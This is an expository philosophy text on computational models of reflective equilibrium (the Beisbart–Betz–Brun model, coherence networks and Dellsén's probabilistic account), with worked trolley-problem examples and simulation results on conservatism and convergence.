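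A global optimum can also fall short of a full equilibrium state. If the agent in case C had given faithfulness a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, it would have stopped after step 3. No other position would have scored higher, but its theory would not have accounted for its commitment to s3. When Anna gets stuck at 0.950, her theory implies exactly what she believes, but her position isn't a full equilibrium state because another one scores higher.

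In each of their four cases, Beisbart and colleagues found that the loop reached a global optimum that was also a full equilibrium state. In case B, the agent starts with s2, s3, s4 and s5, which contradict each other because s2 implies not-s4. It ends with s1 as its theory and rejects s2, which removes the contradiction.

They then ran two larger tests. In the first, they kept the seven sentences and the weights and drew 500 sets of starting commitments at random. Of the fixed points, 95 per cent were global optima, and 75 per cent of those optima were full equilibrium states. In the second, they used the starting commitments of the four cases with 500 random weightings, and the figures fell to 88 and 65 per cent. About 71 per cent of the runs in the first test, and 57 per cent in the second, therefore ended in a full equilibrium state.

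Betz's research group, DebateLab@KIT, calls results like these an "instrumental justification" of the method on its project page *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, meaning that the steps are worth following because they tend to lead to the right kind of state. But both tests used the same small set of sentences, in which two strong principles together cover most of the topic, and this makes a good theory easy to find.

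### What the search costs

For each pair of a sentence and its negation, a set of commitments can include the sentence, its negation or neither, so N pairs allow 3^N sets. In step 3 of the loop, the agent compares all of them, which means 2,187 sets for the seven pairs of case C. Step 2 also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to work out the closure of every consistent theory.

Realistic topics are much larger. Tanja Rechnitzer reconstructed Thomson's trolley paper with 25 sentences and their negations. Freivogel and Cacean calculate in the *Summary* of their report that, with a topic of this size, the agent would have to consider roughly 850 billion candidates each time it revised its commitments. A program that checked a million candidates a second would need almost ten days for one revision.

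Beisbart and colleagues concede that nobody reasons like this. Goodman described adjusting one rule or one inference at a time, whereas their agent rebuilds its theory from scratch in every round. They point out that one could change the steps but keep the scores, for example by allowing at most one commitment to change in each revision.

Freivogel and Cacean tried such a restriction, which they call local search. When the agent revises its theory or its commitments, it considers only the current version and those that differ from it in the attitude to a single sentence. This leaves 2N + 1 candidates, or 51 in Rechnitzer's reconstruction. In their *Introduction*, they compare positions to the squares of a chessboard. An agent that could look for a global optimum directly would see the whole board. In the original loop, the agent sees one row or column at a time, because it holds either the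 theory or the commitments fixed. In local search, it sees only the nearest squares.

An agent that searches locally needs more rounds, and the number grows with the size of the topic. It can also miss improvements that require two changes at once. For example, two principles may imply a judgment only in combination. If neither is useful alone, the agent never adopts the first and so never finds the pair. Freivogel and Cacean suggest that a wider search might help, but worry that the amount of computation would start to explode again. There seems to be some room before that happens, since by their formula 25 sentence pairs give 1,251 candidates if up to two attitudes may change at once and 19,651 if up to three may, which a computer can easily handle. They also suggest letting the agent go back and try another branch when it reaches a dead end.

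The narrower search sometimes does better. According to *Numpy Implementation*, part of the re-models documentation, a local search picks its first theory from the neighbourhood of the empty theory, so the first theory can have at most one principle. With the weights that left her stuck at 0.950, Anna would therefore have to begin with s4, the best single principle, instead of her list of three judgments. She would reverse her judgment about the switch in the first round, accept s4 in the second, and reach the position worth 0.994 that the full search missed.

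### Four variants compared

Freivogel and Cacean tested how often this kind of luck occurs in four variants of the model, including the original, by combining either squared or linear measures with either full or local search. They used topics of six to nine sentence pairs, with 50 randomly generated sets of arguments and 20 random sets of starting commitments for each size. Each weight ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, which allows 36 weightings and brought the total to 576,000 set-ups. When theories or commitments tied, the program followed every option, so a single set-up could produce many runs. They cut off set-ups that passed 400 branches or 100 steps, which left fewer than half a per cent without a result.

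The table gives their main results, counting each distinct fixed point of a set-up once. The third column shows how many of the global optima were reached by at least one run from the given starting commitments.

| Variant | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima reached | Fixed points that are full equilibrium states | Fixed points with consistent commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
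| Squared, full search (the original) | 76% | 49% | 9% | 73% |
| Linear, full search | 73% | 33% | 23% | 73% |
| Squared, local search | 33% | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Linear, local search | 45% | 14% | 20% | 82% |

The first two columns of figures come from the chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*. With full search, about three quarters of the fixed points are global optima, and this share hardly changes as the topic grows from six to nine sentence pairs. With local search the share is much lower and falls as topics get larger, which is a problem because large topics are the only reason to use local search. But these are averages, and where account weighs less than systematicity, the linear variant with local search ends in an optimum at least as often as the other three variants.

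The most sobering result is in the chapter *Full RE States*, where only 9 per cent of the original model's fixed points are full equilibrium states. In the first test by Beisbart and colleagues, about 71 per cent of runs ended in such a state. The range of weights probably explains some of the difference, but not all of it, because their second test also varied the weights and still reached 57 per cent. The seven-sentence topic and the hand-picked starting commitments must also have raised the share in their tests.

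Freivogel and Cacean are not very worried by the low share. They say that less than a full equilibrium state may be enough for someone who wants to make up her mind or understand a subject, or who thinks that justification comes in degrees. That is reasonable for someone who can accept a few mismatches between her theory and her judgments. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to use the theory to decide new cases, since a theory that fails to account for some of her firm judgments may also be wrong about cases she hasn't considered.

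In the chapter on *Consistency*, Freivogel and Cacean examine whether the loop removes contradictions. The scores favour consistency only indirectly, through account, because commitments that match a consistent theory are also consistent. About 55 per cent of the random starting commitments were consistent. When the original model started from consistent commitments, 96 per cent of its fixed points were also consistent. In the other 4 per cent, the loop introduced a contradiction, much as it did for the person above who adopted s4 but kept a judgment that contradicts it. When the starting commitments were inconsistent, only 46 per cent of the fixed points were consistent.

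Freivogel and Cacean consider these shares satisfactory. People recommend the method as a way of removing contradictions, and it succeeds in less than half of the cases, but this average includes weightings that few people would choose. Of the 36 weightings, 16 give faithfulness more weight than account, and a person who cares more about keeping her old views than about fitting them to a theory will naturally keep some contradictions. With the linear measures, the loop never removes a contradiction under those 16 weightings.

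The linear variant with local search looks best on consistency, and even better if one counts runs instead of distinct fixed points. By that count, 95 per cent of its end points are consistent and 48 per cent are full equilibrium states, but counting runs gives more weight to set-ups with many ties. In an appendix called *Trivial Endpoints*, Freivogel and Cacean also report that 32 per cent of the variant's runs end with one principle as the theory and that same sentence as the only commitment. A single commitment is hardly ever inconsistent, so the variant's good record is partly due to agents giving up nearly all their opinions.

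Freivogel and Cacean decline to rank the four variants in general. The original does best on average at reaching global optima, but no variant is best by every criterion and none does badly enough to rule out. They advise choosing a variant for a particular purpose, based on the topic, the range of acceptable weights and the criteria that matter most. They also warn against extrapolating to larger topics, since their largest had nine sentence pairs and they used only 50 sets of arguments of each size. So nobody knows the success rate of any variant on a topic as large as Thomson's paper.

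### Justified by the steps or by the score

The loop can stop at a position that doesn't have the best score, so Beisbart and colleagues ask which of the two justifies a person's views. She could be justified because she followed the right rules, wherever they led, or because her position scores well, in which case the rules are only a means of finding such positions. Their success rates make sense only on the second answer, since they measure how often the loop reaches an optimum. If moral facts exist independently, the rules and the score are both more or less reliable guides to them. For a constructivist, the choice between the two answers determines what makes a value correct.

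If the score justifies, the correct values are those in a global optimum, and following the loop does not itself justify the result. Anna is then mistaken when she stops at 0.950 and permits the bystander to divert the trolley, although her theory fits her judgments perfectly and she has followed every step. This is attractive for a constructivist, because it explains how someone can follow the procedure sincerely and still get the wrong answer. But it also makes every detail of the achievement function, including the penalty of 0.3, the squaring and the flawed measure of systematicity, part of what makes an action right or wrong. And on a topic with 25 sentence pairs, nobody could compare all the positions to find out which one scores highest. The constructivist would then be much like someone who believes in moral facts, confident that there is an answer but unable to look it up.

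If following the steps is what justifies a position, Anna's position at 0.950 is as justified as any other she could reach by following them. But with the same judgments, arguments and weights, Anna permits the bystander to divert the trolley if she compares every theory in each round, and forbids it if she changes one sentence at a time. It is hard to believe that the ethics of diverting a trolley depends on how many theories she compares. In case C, a random pick between two theories would settle which values are correct.

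A defender of the steps would have to explain why one way of revising has an authority that the others lack. One possible reason is that a person who revises her views piece by piece can understand and accept each change, whereas with an exhaustive search she sees only the result. But this reason favours something like local search over the original loop, and local search reaches fewer of the optima.

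Beisbart and colleagues mention a third possibility, which they associate with Elgin, that avoids choosing between the two answers. They suggest that one way to model it is to add conditions about the process to the definition of an equilibrium state. For instance, values might count as correct only if they belong to a global optimum that the person can reach from her own starting point by acceptable steps. In Freivogel and Cacean's simulations, the original loop reached only 49 per cent of the global optima, so this condition would disqualify about half of them. Some people would then have no correct values. Anna, for example, has only one global optimum under the weights that leave her stuck, and the original loop never takes her there.

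## Coherence networks and probabilistic models

In the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model, Anna's theory and her commitments are separate, and she revises them in turn. In an older family of models, principles and judgments form a single network, and she decides about all of them together. Finnur Dellsén has more recently proposed separating them further than the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model does, because he thinks judging and accepting a theory are different attitudes.

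### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

The network models began as an account of scientific reasoning. In *Explanatory coherence* (1989), the philosopher Paul Thagard gave seven principles for when a hypothesis fits with other claims, for instance because it explains them. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) extended the approach to many kinds of thinking, including ethics.

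Their model starts from a finite set of *elements*, which in ethics are principles and judgments. Weighted constraints join some pairs of elements. A positive constraint joins elements that fit together, such as a principle and a judgment that it justifies, and a person satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative constraint joins elements that conflict, and she satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. Often no division of the elements into accepted and rejected satisfies every constraint, so the task is to find the division whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight, W.

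On this definition, swapping the accepted and rejected groups never changes the score, because elements on the same side stay on the same side. The best division is therefore never unique. Thagard and Verbeurgt give an example with two rival hypotheses, one of which explains two observations while the other explains only one of them. If all weights are equal, accepting the better hypothesis and both observations satisfies three of the four constraints. Accepting only the worse hypothesis and rejecting both observations also satisfies three.

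To avoid such results, a modeller has to favour some elements from the start. Thagard and Verbeurgt call a coherence problem *pure* if it favours none, *foundational* if it accepts some elements outright, and *discriminating* if it favours some but lets the rest outweigh them. They note that every coherence theory implemented on a computer by then was discriminating. In science the favoured elements are observations, which the world partly causes. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that it is harder to see what connects a moral judgment to anything outside the network. A constructivist would not look for such a connection, but she also has to favour some judgments, because otherwise nothing would count against rejecting them all.

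### The trolley sentences as a network

Anna's trolley judgments can serve as a test. The example is not Thagard and Verbeurgt's, and the results are hand calculations from their definitions. The principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone (s4) supports her judgments about the judge (s1) and the bridge (s3), so a positive constraint of weight w joins it to each. It conflicts with her judgment that the bystander may divert the trolley (s2), so a negative constraint of weight v joins those two. Because Anna starts with the three judgments, a positive constraint of weight d joins each of them to an extra element that she always accepts.

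| Accepted | Rejected | Weight lost | Best division if |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s3, s4 | s2 | d | d is below both v and 2w |
| s1, s2, s3 | s4 | 2w | 2w is below both d and v |
| s1, s2, s3, s4 | none | v | v is below both d and 2w |

The other thirteen divisions all lose more than d, so none can be best. In the first row, Anna gives up her judgment about the switch. In the second, she keeps that judgment and rejects the principle. In the third, she accepts a contradiction. A modeller can prevent this by giving negative constraints a large weight.

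The model has no measure of systematicity, but a principle's scope still counts in its favor. If s4 supported ten judgments instead of two, Anna would lose 10w by rejecting it and keeping the judgments. Because W is a plain sum, the verdict can also flip abruptly, as in the linear variants that Freivogel and Cacean tested. When v is large, Anna changes her mind about the switch as soon as d passes 2w.

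Unlike the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model, a network easily represents strength of conviction, because each judgment can have its own d. But the results can be odd. Suppose Anna's judgment about the switch has a weight of 2.5 and the other two have a weight of 1, while w is 1.5 and v is 3. In the best division, she keeps her judgment about the switch but rejects both the principle and her judgments that the judge and the bystander on the bridge must not kill. This division has a loss of 2, while keeping all three judgments and rejecting the principle, as one would expect her to do, has a loss of 3.

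This happens because a positive constraint is satisfied either by accepting both elements or by rejecting both. The principle implies that the judge must not frame an innocent person, so accepting the principle is a reason to accept that judgment. Rejecting the principle is no reason to reject the judgment, but the network treats it as one.

### How a network settles

With n elements there are 2ⁿ possible divisions, or more than 10³⁰ for 100 elements. Thagard and Verbeurgt's proof implies that there is probably no fast method that always finds the most coherent one. The proof uses MAX CUT, the problem of splitting the points of a diagram into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. MAX CUT is a coherence problem with only negative constraints, so a fast method for maximising coherence would also solve MAX CUT, and with it a large class of problems for which nobody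 has found a fast method.

They therefore approximate. In their preferred method, each element becomes a unit in a simple neural network, with an activation between −1 and 1. Positive constraints become links through which units raise each other's activation, and negative constraints become links through which they lower it. All units start at a small value such as 0.01 and then change together, over and over, by a rule such as this:

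net input to j = sum over all linked units i of (weight of the link × activation of i)

new activation of j = old activation × (1 − decay) + net input × room left

The decay is a small number such as 0.05. The room left is the distance from the unit's current activation to 1 if the net input is positive, and to −1 otherwise. When the activations stop changing, a person accepts the elements whose units have activations above zero.

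Thagard and Verbeurgt answer the old objection that justification by coherence is circular by arguing that no element is evaluated before the others, since each unit's activation depends at every step on all the units linked to it. This removes the regress, but it provides no further support for the starting weights.

In practice the networks settle quickly. Thagard's program for scientific and legal cases handled more than 150 propositions, and every network settled in fewer than 200 rounds. Thagard and Verbeurgt found that two quite different algorithms gave the same answers as the network on the examples they tried, except where there were ties. But they could not prove that a network always settles, or that it settles on the best division.

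Anna's network can miss the best division. Let d be 1, w be 0.8 and v be 3. In the best division, Anna gives up her judgment about the switch, at a loss of 1. But at the start, two links of 0.8 push the principle's activation up and one link of 3 pushes it down. If all the weights are scaled down in proportion, so that activations change gradually, the principle's activation soon falls below zero and stays there. Anna then keeps her three judgments and rejects the principle, at a loss of 1.6. No single change would reduce this loss. She would have to accept the principle and give up her judgment about the switch at the same time. The alternating loop stopped short of the best position for the same reason.

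Another of their algorithms, adapted from a method that Goemans and Williamson devised for MAX CUT, is guaranteed to satisfy at least 87.8 per cent of the weight that the best division would. In Anna's network, the best division satisfies a weight of 6.6 and the one where she gets stuck satisfies 6.0, or 91 per cent of that, so either verdict on the bystander would meet the guarantee.

### Ethical networks

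Thagard applied the theory to morality in *Ethical coherence* (1998), which argues that justifying principles and judgments involves four kinds of coherence: deductive, explanatory, analogical and deliberative. His book *Coherence in thought and action* (2000) organises its treatment of ethics around the same four kinds. One of his networks concerns whether Paul Bernardo, a convicted Canadian murderer, should be executed. The link between "capital punishment is wrong" and "Bernardo should not be executed" is deductive. Explanatory coherence would cover whether executions deter murderers, and deliberative coherence would cover whether they serve a society's goals.

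Because all of these can belong to one network, a change in someone's view about deterrence can alter her moral principles, and vice versa. This is close to what Daniels wanted from wide reflective equilibrium. The Beisbart–Betz–Brun model can only hold such background beliefs fixed.

The constraints in Thagard and Verbeurgt's model join only two elements at a time, so a constraint cannot express an argument with two premises. The verdict on Bernardo, for example, follows from the principle only with the further premise that executing him would be capital punishment. Moral arguments often have this form, because they combine a principle with a fact about the case. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that their model cannot represent three claims that are inconsistent together although any two of them are compatible. The Beisbart–Betz–Brun model is better in this respect, since its arguments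 can have any number of premises.

Marcello Guarini's *Computation, Coherence, and Ethical Reasoning* (2007) rejects the role Thagard gives to coherence in practical reasoning, though not every use of coherence. One difficulty is how to set the network's weights. A modeller could tune them until the network agrees with verdicts she is already sure of. But then she is adjusting general rules to particular judgments herself, and much of the process the model was supposed to describe takes place outside it.

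Levent Yilmaz, Ana Franco-Watkins and Timothy Kroecker applied the approach to machine ethics in a 2016 conference paper and in *Computational models of ethical decision-making* (2017). They call their model a coherence-driven model of reflective equilibrium. It uses constraint satisfaction to assess several ethical principles at once and to manage conflicts between them according to context.

### Whether the networks leave out the method

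Beisbart and colleagues object that such models do not capture the core of reflective equilibrium, because they never confront a person's commitments with a separate theory. They direct this objection at Yilmaz and colleagues in particular, and also say that Thagard formalises coherence without distinguishing commitments from theories.

In their own model, the separation let Anna try out s4 as her theory in the first trolley example before she believed it. The mismatch with her judgments then gave her a reason to revise. In a network she can only accept or reject s4, so she cannot use it as a theory without believing it. The intermediate values of the activations are steps in a calculation and do not represent a theory she is considering.

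Still, the charge is weaker than it looks. Thagard and Verbeurgt list principles and judgments as different kinds of elements, and in the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model any sentence may serve as a principle. In a full equilibrium state, no gap remains between theory and commitments. If the end state is what justifies a position, as Beisbart and colleagues tend to think, it should not matter much that a network takes different steps, provided it scores end states sensibly.

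A modeller could restore the separation between theory and commitments inside a network by giving each sentence two elements, one for the theory and one for the commitments, and joining them with a positive constraint. The weight of these constraints would then serve as account. But the network would still treat implication as if it ran both ways, which is the fault that made Anna drop her judgment about the judge. This seems a more serious objection than the one Beisbart and colleagues make, because it concerns which positions score best and not only how a person reaches them.

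### Accepting the most probable theory

Dellsén's *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium* starts from the observation that people hold some judgments more firmly than others. He identifies judgments with *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A theory is something a person *accepts*, meaning that she adopts a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. Acceptance is all or nothing, and she can accept a claim she thinks is probably false.

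Dellsén shows that an agent should not simply accept every claim whose probability passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and she gives two independent claims a probability of 0.8 each. She would accept both claims but not their conjunction, whose probability is 0.64. Yet using two claims as premises seems to require using them together.

He proposes instead to compare *comprehensive theories*, which answer every question a person has about the topic. A person is in reflective equilibrium if her credences obey the laws of probability and everything she accepts follows from the one comprehensive theory that is more probable than any other. Her accepted claims are then consistent and include their own logical consequences, because they all follow from one consistent theory.

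The four trolley sentences again provide an example, with invented credences. Their logical relations allow nine comprehensive theories, of which Anna gives six some probability:

| Comprehensive theory | Probability |
|---|---|
| s1, not-s2, s3, s4 | 0.30 |
| s1, s2, s3, not-s4 | 0.25 |
| s1, s2, not-s3, not-s4 | 0.20 |
| not-s1, s2, s3, not-s4 | 0.10 |
| not-s1, s2, not-s3, not-s4 | 0.10 |
| s1, not-s2, s3, not-s4 | 0.05 |

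Adding up the rows gives a probability of 0.80 for her judgment about the judge, 0.65 for the switch and 0.70 for the bridge, but only 0.30 for the principle. She still accepts the principle, and with it the claim that the bystander may not divert the trolley, because the theory in the first row is the most probable. Dellsén regards such cases as a strength of his model, since philosophers often "bite the bullet" and accept an implausible verdict because it belongs to a theory that does better as a whole than its rivals.

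The result depends on which questions Anna asks. Suppose she also asks why the principle holds, if it does, and finds two explanations equally likely. The first row now splits into two comprehensive theories with a probability of 0.15 each. Someone who rejects the principle has nothing to explain, so the second row keeps its 0.25 and becomes the most probable. Anna now accepts that the bystander may divert the trolley, although none of her credences in the four sentences has changed. The choice of questions can therefore affect the result much as the choice of sentence pool does in the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model.

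Dellsén separates judgments from theories more sharply than Beisbart and colleagues do, but Anna's credences determine what she accepts, and what she accepts never changes her credences. She still thinks it 65 per cent likely that the bystander may act. Dellsén argues that raising her credence in a theory merely because she had accepted it would violate the usual rules for updating beliefs and expose her to a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. This is a good reason within probability theory. But Goodman and Rawls described a person who changes her judgments to fit a principle, whereas in Dellsén's equilibrium Anna accepts the principle over a conflicting judgment and keeps the same credence in that judgment.

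Dellsén also acknowledges that he describes the end state and not how to reach it. Brun and colleagues point out that any method for reaching it would have to turn incoherent credences and inconsistent acceptances into coherent ones, and that someone still has to work this out. This matters because the way the incoherence is repaired may settle the moral question. Suppose Anna starts with a credence of 0.9 in each of her three judgments and 0.5 in the principle. These credences are incoherent, because the principle is incompatible with her judgment about the switch, so her credences in the two can't add up to more than 1. If she lowers her credence in the principle to 0.1, the most probable theory lets the bystander divert the trolley. If she instead lowers her credence in the judgment to 0.5, the most probable theory forbids it. Dellsén hopes that recent work on degrees of coherence will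 help with such repairs, but his model does not determine which one she should make.

### Starting judgments and unique answers

The three kinds of models give a person's starting judgments different roles, and they also treat ties differently.

| | Beisbart–Betz–Brun model | Coherence network | Dellsén's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How starting judgments enter | As initial commitments of equal weight, which faithfulness protects throughout | As favoured elements, each with its own weight | As credences, which may change before the model applies |
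| What happens in a tie | There are several global optima, and a random pick may decide which one the loop reaches | There are several best divisions, and always at least two if no element is favoured | The person accepts neither theory |

Dellsén's model is the only one that does not record a person's initial commitments. It treats coherent credences the same whether she has held them all her life or adopted them this morning to remove a contradiction. It has no counterpart to faithfulness, so Elgin's presumption in favour of initial commitments would have to come from an account of how credences change, which the model lacks.

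His model also comes closest to giving a single answer, since exact ties between probabilities are rare. When a tie occurs, the definition doesn't let a person accept anything that depends on choosing between the theories. Dellsén is unsure whether this is right, and suggests that she might accept whatever all the tied theories imply. If Anna found her two theories about lying equally probable, and more probable than any other, she could then accept that it is wrong to lie about the brakes and right to lie to the man with the knife. She would have no view about the wedding speech or the dying patient.

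## How much the starting judgments decide

These models all start from what a person already thinks, and nobody chooses her first opinions. Anna's come from her upbringing, her reading and her temperament. Knight quotes Elgin's worry that what we accept is "vulnerable to vagaries of history and personality". Defenders of reflective equilibrium hope that the process of adjustment corrects for such accidents, but many critics think it mostly preserves them.

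### The objections

*Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel 2023), a doctoral thesis on the role of simplicity and similar virtues in reflective equilibrium, traces much of the criticism of the method to two complaints. Critics object that the method gives people too little reason to change their minds, and that people who start with different views end with different views. They conclude from either complaint that being in equilibrium is not enough to justify what a person thinks.

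Peter Singer made both complaints in 1974. He took Rawls to treat judgments as fixed once a person has considered them. Freivogel regards this as a misunderstanding, since Rawls let people revise any of their considered judgments. Singer's 2005 version of the objection does not depend on that reading. He objects that reflective equilibrium has us judge a moral theory largely by whether it agrees with earlier judgments we are unwilling to abandon, rather than by its own coherence and plausibility.

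In 1985, Brandt imagined a person who gives each of her moral statements a degree of credence and adjusts them until they cohere. He thought this was "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices", because she evaluates each statement only by how well it fits her other statements. His objection would apply even if she changed her mind about a great deal.

Kelly and McGrath's 2010 objection applies even if everyone reasons well. They grant for the sake of argument that each person would always reach the same result from her own starting point, but they deny that people with different starting points would all reach the same result. They also doubt that Rawls's conditions on considered judgments help. The conditions concern how a person holds a judgment, such as whether she is calm, confident and has nothing to gain, and a person can meet them while holding a monstrous judgment.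 If a defender adds that the starting judgments must also be reasonable, Kelly and McGrath reply that the method has become uninteresting, because the hard question is now what makes a starting judgment reasonable.

For example, suppose David's only view on the trolley sentences is that a judge may frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages. He makes this his theory and accepts its only consequence, that the principle about letting five die (s4) is false. His theory now accounts for everything he believes, has a single principle, and preserves his starting commitment. He scores a perfect 1 under the formulas of the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model, whatever the weights. Anna, who thinks the judge must not do this, never scored above 0.994.

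A related objection is called "garbage in, garbage out". Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett illustrated it in 1980 with the gambler's fallacy. A roulette player believes that 23 is likely to come up because it hasn't come up for a long time, and he has many similar beliefs about other games. He also accepts the general principle that an outcome becomes more probable the longer it fails to occur. The principle accounts for his beliefs and nothing he has considered contradicts it, so he seems to be in equilibrium even though the principle is false.

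The usual answer is that he has considered too little. If he adds basic probability theory to his background beliefs, his principle conflicts with it and he has to give something up. The method allows him to give up probability theory, but Freivogel points out that he would then have to rebuild a theory that works well in many other areas. Morality may not have background theories as secure as this one. Carson Strong objects that the judgments behind such theories can be just as biased. Sem de Maagt objects that if the answer to every problem is to consider more things, the method is hardly distinguishable from thinking in general.

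Another answer would be to screen the starting judgments more strictly. Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue against this in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*. They see some appeal in ignoring judgments that are probably distorted, but think the method becomes stronger if people assess such judgments as part of the process. They also think critics focus too much on the starting conditions and overlook the method's holistic and social side. Their argument assumes that the process of adjustment is strong enough to expose a bad judgment, which can be checked to some extent in a formal model.

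### How much people change their minds

Freivogel describes a deliberately conservative procedure, which he calls *streamlining*, as a comparison for judging whether a method is too conservative. If a person's commitments are consistent, she picks the smallest group of them that implies all the rest, makes this group her theory, and accepts whatever else follows from it. If they are inconsistent, she first discards as few as she can to make them consistent. Freivogel does not attribute this procedure to any author, but thinks it comes close to the simple picture of reflective equilibrium that critics attack.

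In the first trolley example, the model changed Anna's position more than streamlining would have. None of her three judgments follows from the other two, so streamlining would make all three her theory and add only the rejection of s4. Under the model, she instead adopted s4 and reversed her view about the bystander at the switch.

Freivogel pursued the question in a chapter of the thesis and in an article, *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?* (2024). His poster on the simulations, *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, describes 11,250 set-ups, made from 225 argument structures, each with 25 sets of starting commitments and two weightings. He measured how far the final commitments were from the initial ones, how often inconsistencies survived, and how few principles could generate the final commitments. He compared the model with streamlining for distance and simplicity.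 For inconsistencies he used an even cruder procedure, in which a person keeps her commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random.

With one of the two weightings, the model did worse than the crude procedures on distance and inconsistencies, and about equally well on simplicity. With the other, it did better on all three. Freivogel reports that the weightings that do well generally give a lot of weight to account and systematicity, and concludes that the method is not too conservative.

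The results support only a weaker conclusion, that someone can follow the method without being conservative if she has suitable weights. But the model doesn't specify which weights she should have. A person attached to her prejudices is likely to give faithfulness a high weight, and this is not a mistake by the model's standards.

A larger set of simulations in the thesis shows how much the weight of faithfulness matters. Freivogel combined ten random argument structures, 100 sets of starting commitments for each and 276 weightings, and looked at the fixed points that were also global optima. Where account weighed more than faithfulness, on average 74 per cent of these optima were full equilibrium states, rising to 93 per cent where account weighed more than three times as much. Where faithfulness weighed at least as much as account, the share was 13 per cent. A person with such weights usually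 stops in a position that no other outscores, even though her theory and her judgments still don't match.

A low weight for faithfulness doesn't guarantee change either. Anna gave it only 0.10 and still got stuck at 0.950, exactly where streamlining would have put her.

Measuring inconsistency is also a limited test of whether the method removes bad starting judgments. It can show that someone still holds contradictory views, but the gambler's beliefs about roulette don't contradict each other, and David starts with only one belief. The critics worried mostly about prejudices that fit together well. Beisbart and colleagues say that mutual adjustment can improve a person's commitments, and it can certainly make them more consistent and easier to systematise. Brandt would answer that these changes have no bearing on whether the prejudices were any good.

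### Whether people end up closer together

To test the complaint about convergence, Freivogel generated 13,000 random argument structures, each with seven sentence pairs and five to eight arguments with one or two premises. To represent two people thinking about the same topic, he gave each structure two random sets of starting commitments with at least three sentences each, for a total of 26,000 set-ups. He used the weights from Anna's first trolley example, 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, because an earlier search had shown that they often lead to full equilibrium states.

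He counted only full equilibrium states that the loop reached, reasoning that a poor result should not count against the method if the person could still improve on it. This is fair to the method, but it leaves out nearly half of the set-ups, since only 13,621 of the 26,000 led to a full equilibrium state.

A single starting point usually led to a single result in these simulations, but not always. In 2,444 pairs, each person reached exactly one full equilibrium state, and in 648 of those pairs (27 per cent) both reached the same one. Freivogel calls this rate respectable for people whose starting views were drawn at random, but concedes that a larger group would agree completely even less often.

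People can of course come closer without agreeing on everything. Following Folke Tersman, Freivogel calls two positions *compatible* if a person could accept both without inconsistency. He also measures how *similar* they are:

Similarity = 1 − (2 × number of contradictions + number of sentences on which only one person takes a side) / (2N)

where N is again the number of sentence pairs. Unlike the model's own measure of faithfulness, this one treats a contradiction as worse than silence.

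The four trolley sentences are enough to show how much the end points can differ. As before, s1 forbids framing the innocent person, s2 permits diverting the trolley, s3 forbids pushing the man, and s4 is the principle about letting five die. The four end points below, calculated by hand with Freivogel's weights, are all full equilibrium states.

| Person | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
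| Anna | s1, s2, s3 | s1, not-s2, s3, s4 |
| Ben | s1, not-s2 | s1, not-s2, s3, s4 |
| Carla | s2 | s2, not-s4 |
| David | not-s1 | not-s1, not-s4 |

Anna and Ben contradict each other about the switch at first, but s4 is the best theory for both, and they end with the same views. Their similarity rises from 0.625 to 1. Anna and Carla agree about the switch, and nothing in their starting views conflicts. But Carla, who has no opinion about judges or bridges, needs only s2 as her theory, while Anna adopts s4 and gives up s2. Their similarity falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

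In Freivogel's simulations, cases like Anna and Ben were more common than cases like Anna and Carla. He looked at the 3,940 pairs in which both people reached at least one full equilibrium state. Some people reached several, so there were 7,368 pairs of results. Of these, 7 per cent had compatible starting positions and 31 per cent had compatible end positions. Incompatible starting positions led to compatible results in 27 per cent of cases, and compatible ones led to incompatible results in 17 per cent. Freivogel explains that the second outcome happens when every theory that covers both people's starting views is very unsystematic, so each person picks a better theory and the two theories conflict. This is true of Anna and Carla, because no theory covers s1, s2 and s3 with fewer than three principles.

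Median similarity also rose slightly, and it rose most for pairs that had little in common at the start. People who started with similar views tended to end with similar views.

Part of the increase in compatibility comes from each person making her own views consistent, rather than from the two people moving closer together. As Freivogel notes, two positions automatically count as incompatible if one of them is inconsistent by itself, and many random starting positions are. Positions in a full equilibrium state are always consistent. A rough estimate suggests that this part of the increase is large. In Freivogel and Cacean's simulations, 55 per cent of the random starting positions were consistent. If the same share held here, both people would have started with consistent positions in about 30 per cent of the pairs, and about 23 per cent of those pairs would have been compatible. The more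 informative comparison would then be between 23 and 31 per cent. The estimate borrows a figure from simulations with other topics and starting positions, so it is only an indication.

Freivogel attributes the gain in agreement to systematicity. It limits the theories that people seriously consider to those with few principles and many consequences, which leaves them fewer ways to disagree. In further simulations, he found that the share of compatible results rose with the weight given to systematicity. He thinks critics have overlooked this part of the method, and he seems to be right. When they say that anyone can make her prejudices coherent with a few small changes, they usually have in mind a method that requires consistency and fit but not a systematic theory.

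### Whether anything goes

The most extreme form of the complaint is that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 random structures with seven sentence pairs each and ran the model from all 2,186 possible non-empty starting positions. In the median structure, 870 of these led to a full equilibrium state, but to only 22 different sets of final commitments. In one structure he describes in detail, 1,143 starting positions led to 22 end positions, and the typical end position was reached from 23 of them.

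This model clearly yields fewer results than starting points, though De Maagt had suggested there might be as many. But Freivogel also found that in all 30 structures, every sentence belonged to some end position, and so did its negation. For any moral claim in the pool, then, the method leads someone to accept it from one starting point and to deny it from another. The end positions from a single starting point included every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

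He reads these results as a defence of the method. A person can't justify whatever she likes, because her starting commitments and the arguments usually leave her few options. Different people can justify opposite claims, but he thinks this is because their situations differ, and the disagreement need not be final. Someone who learns that others have reached a very different equilibrium has a reason to doubt her own and keep reflecting. He therefore recommends a pluralist view, on which several positions can be justified, each relative to a starting point and a set of arguments. DePaul had predicted something similar, that the method would lead people to a small number of moral views that still differ significantly.

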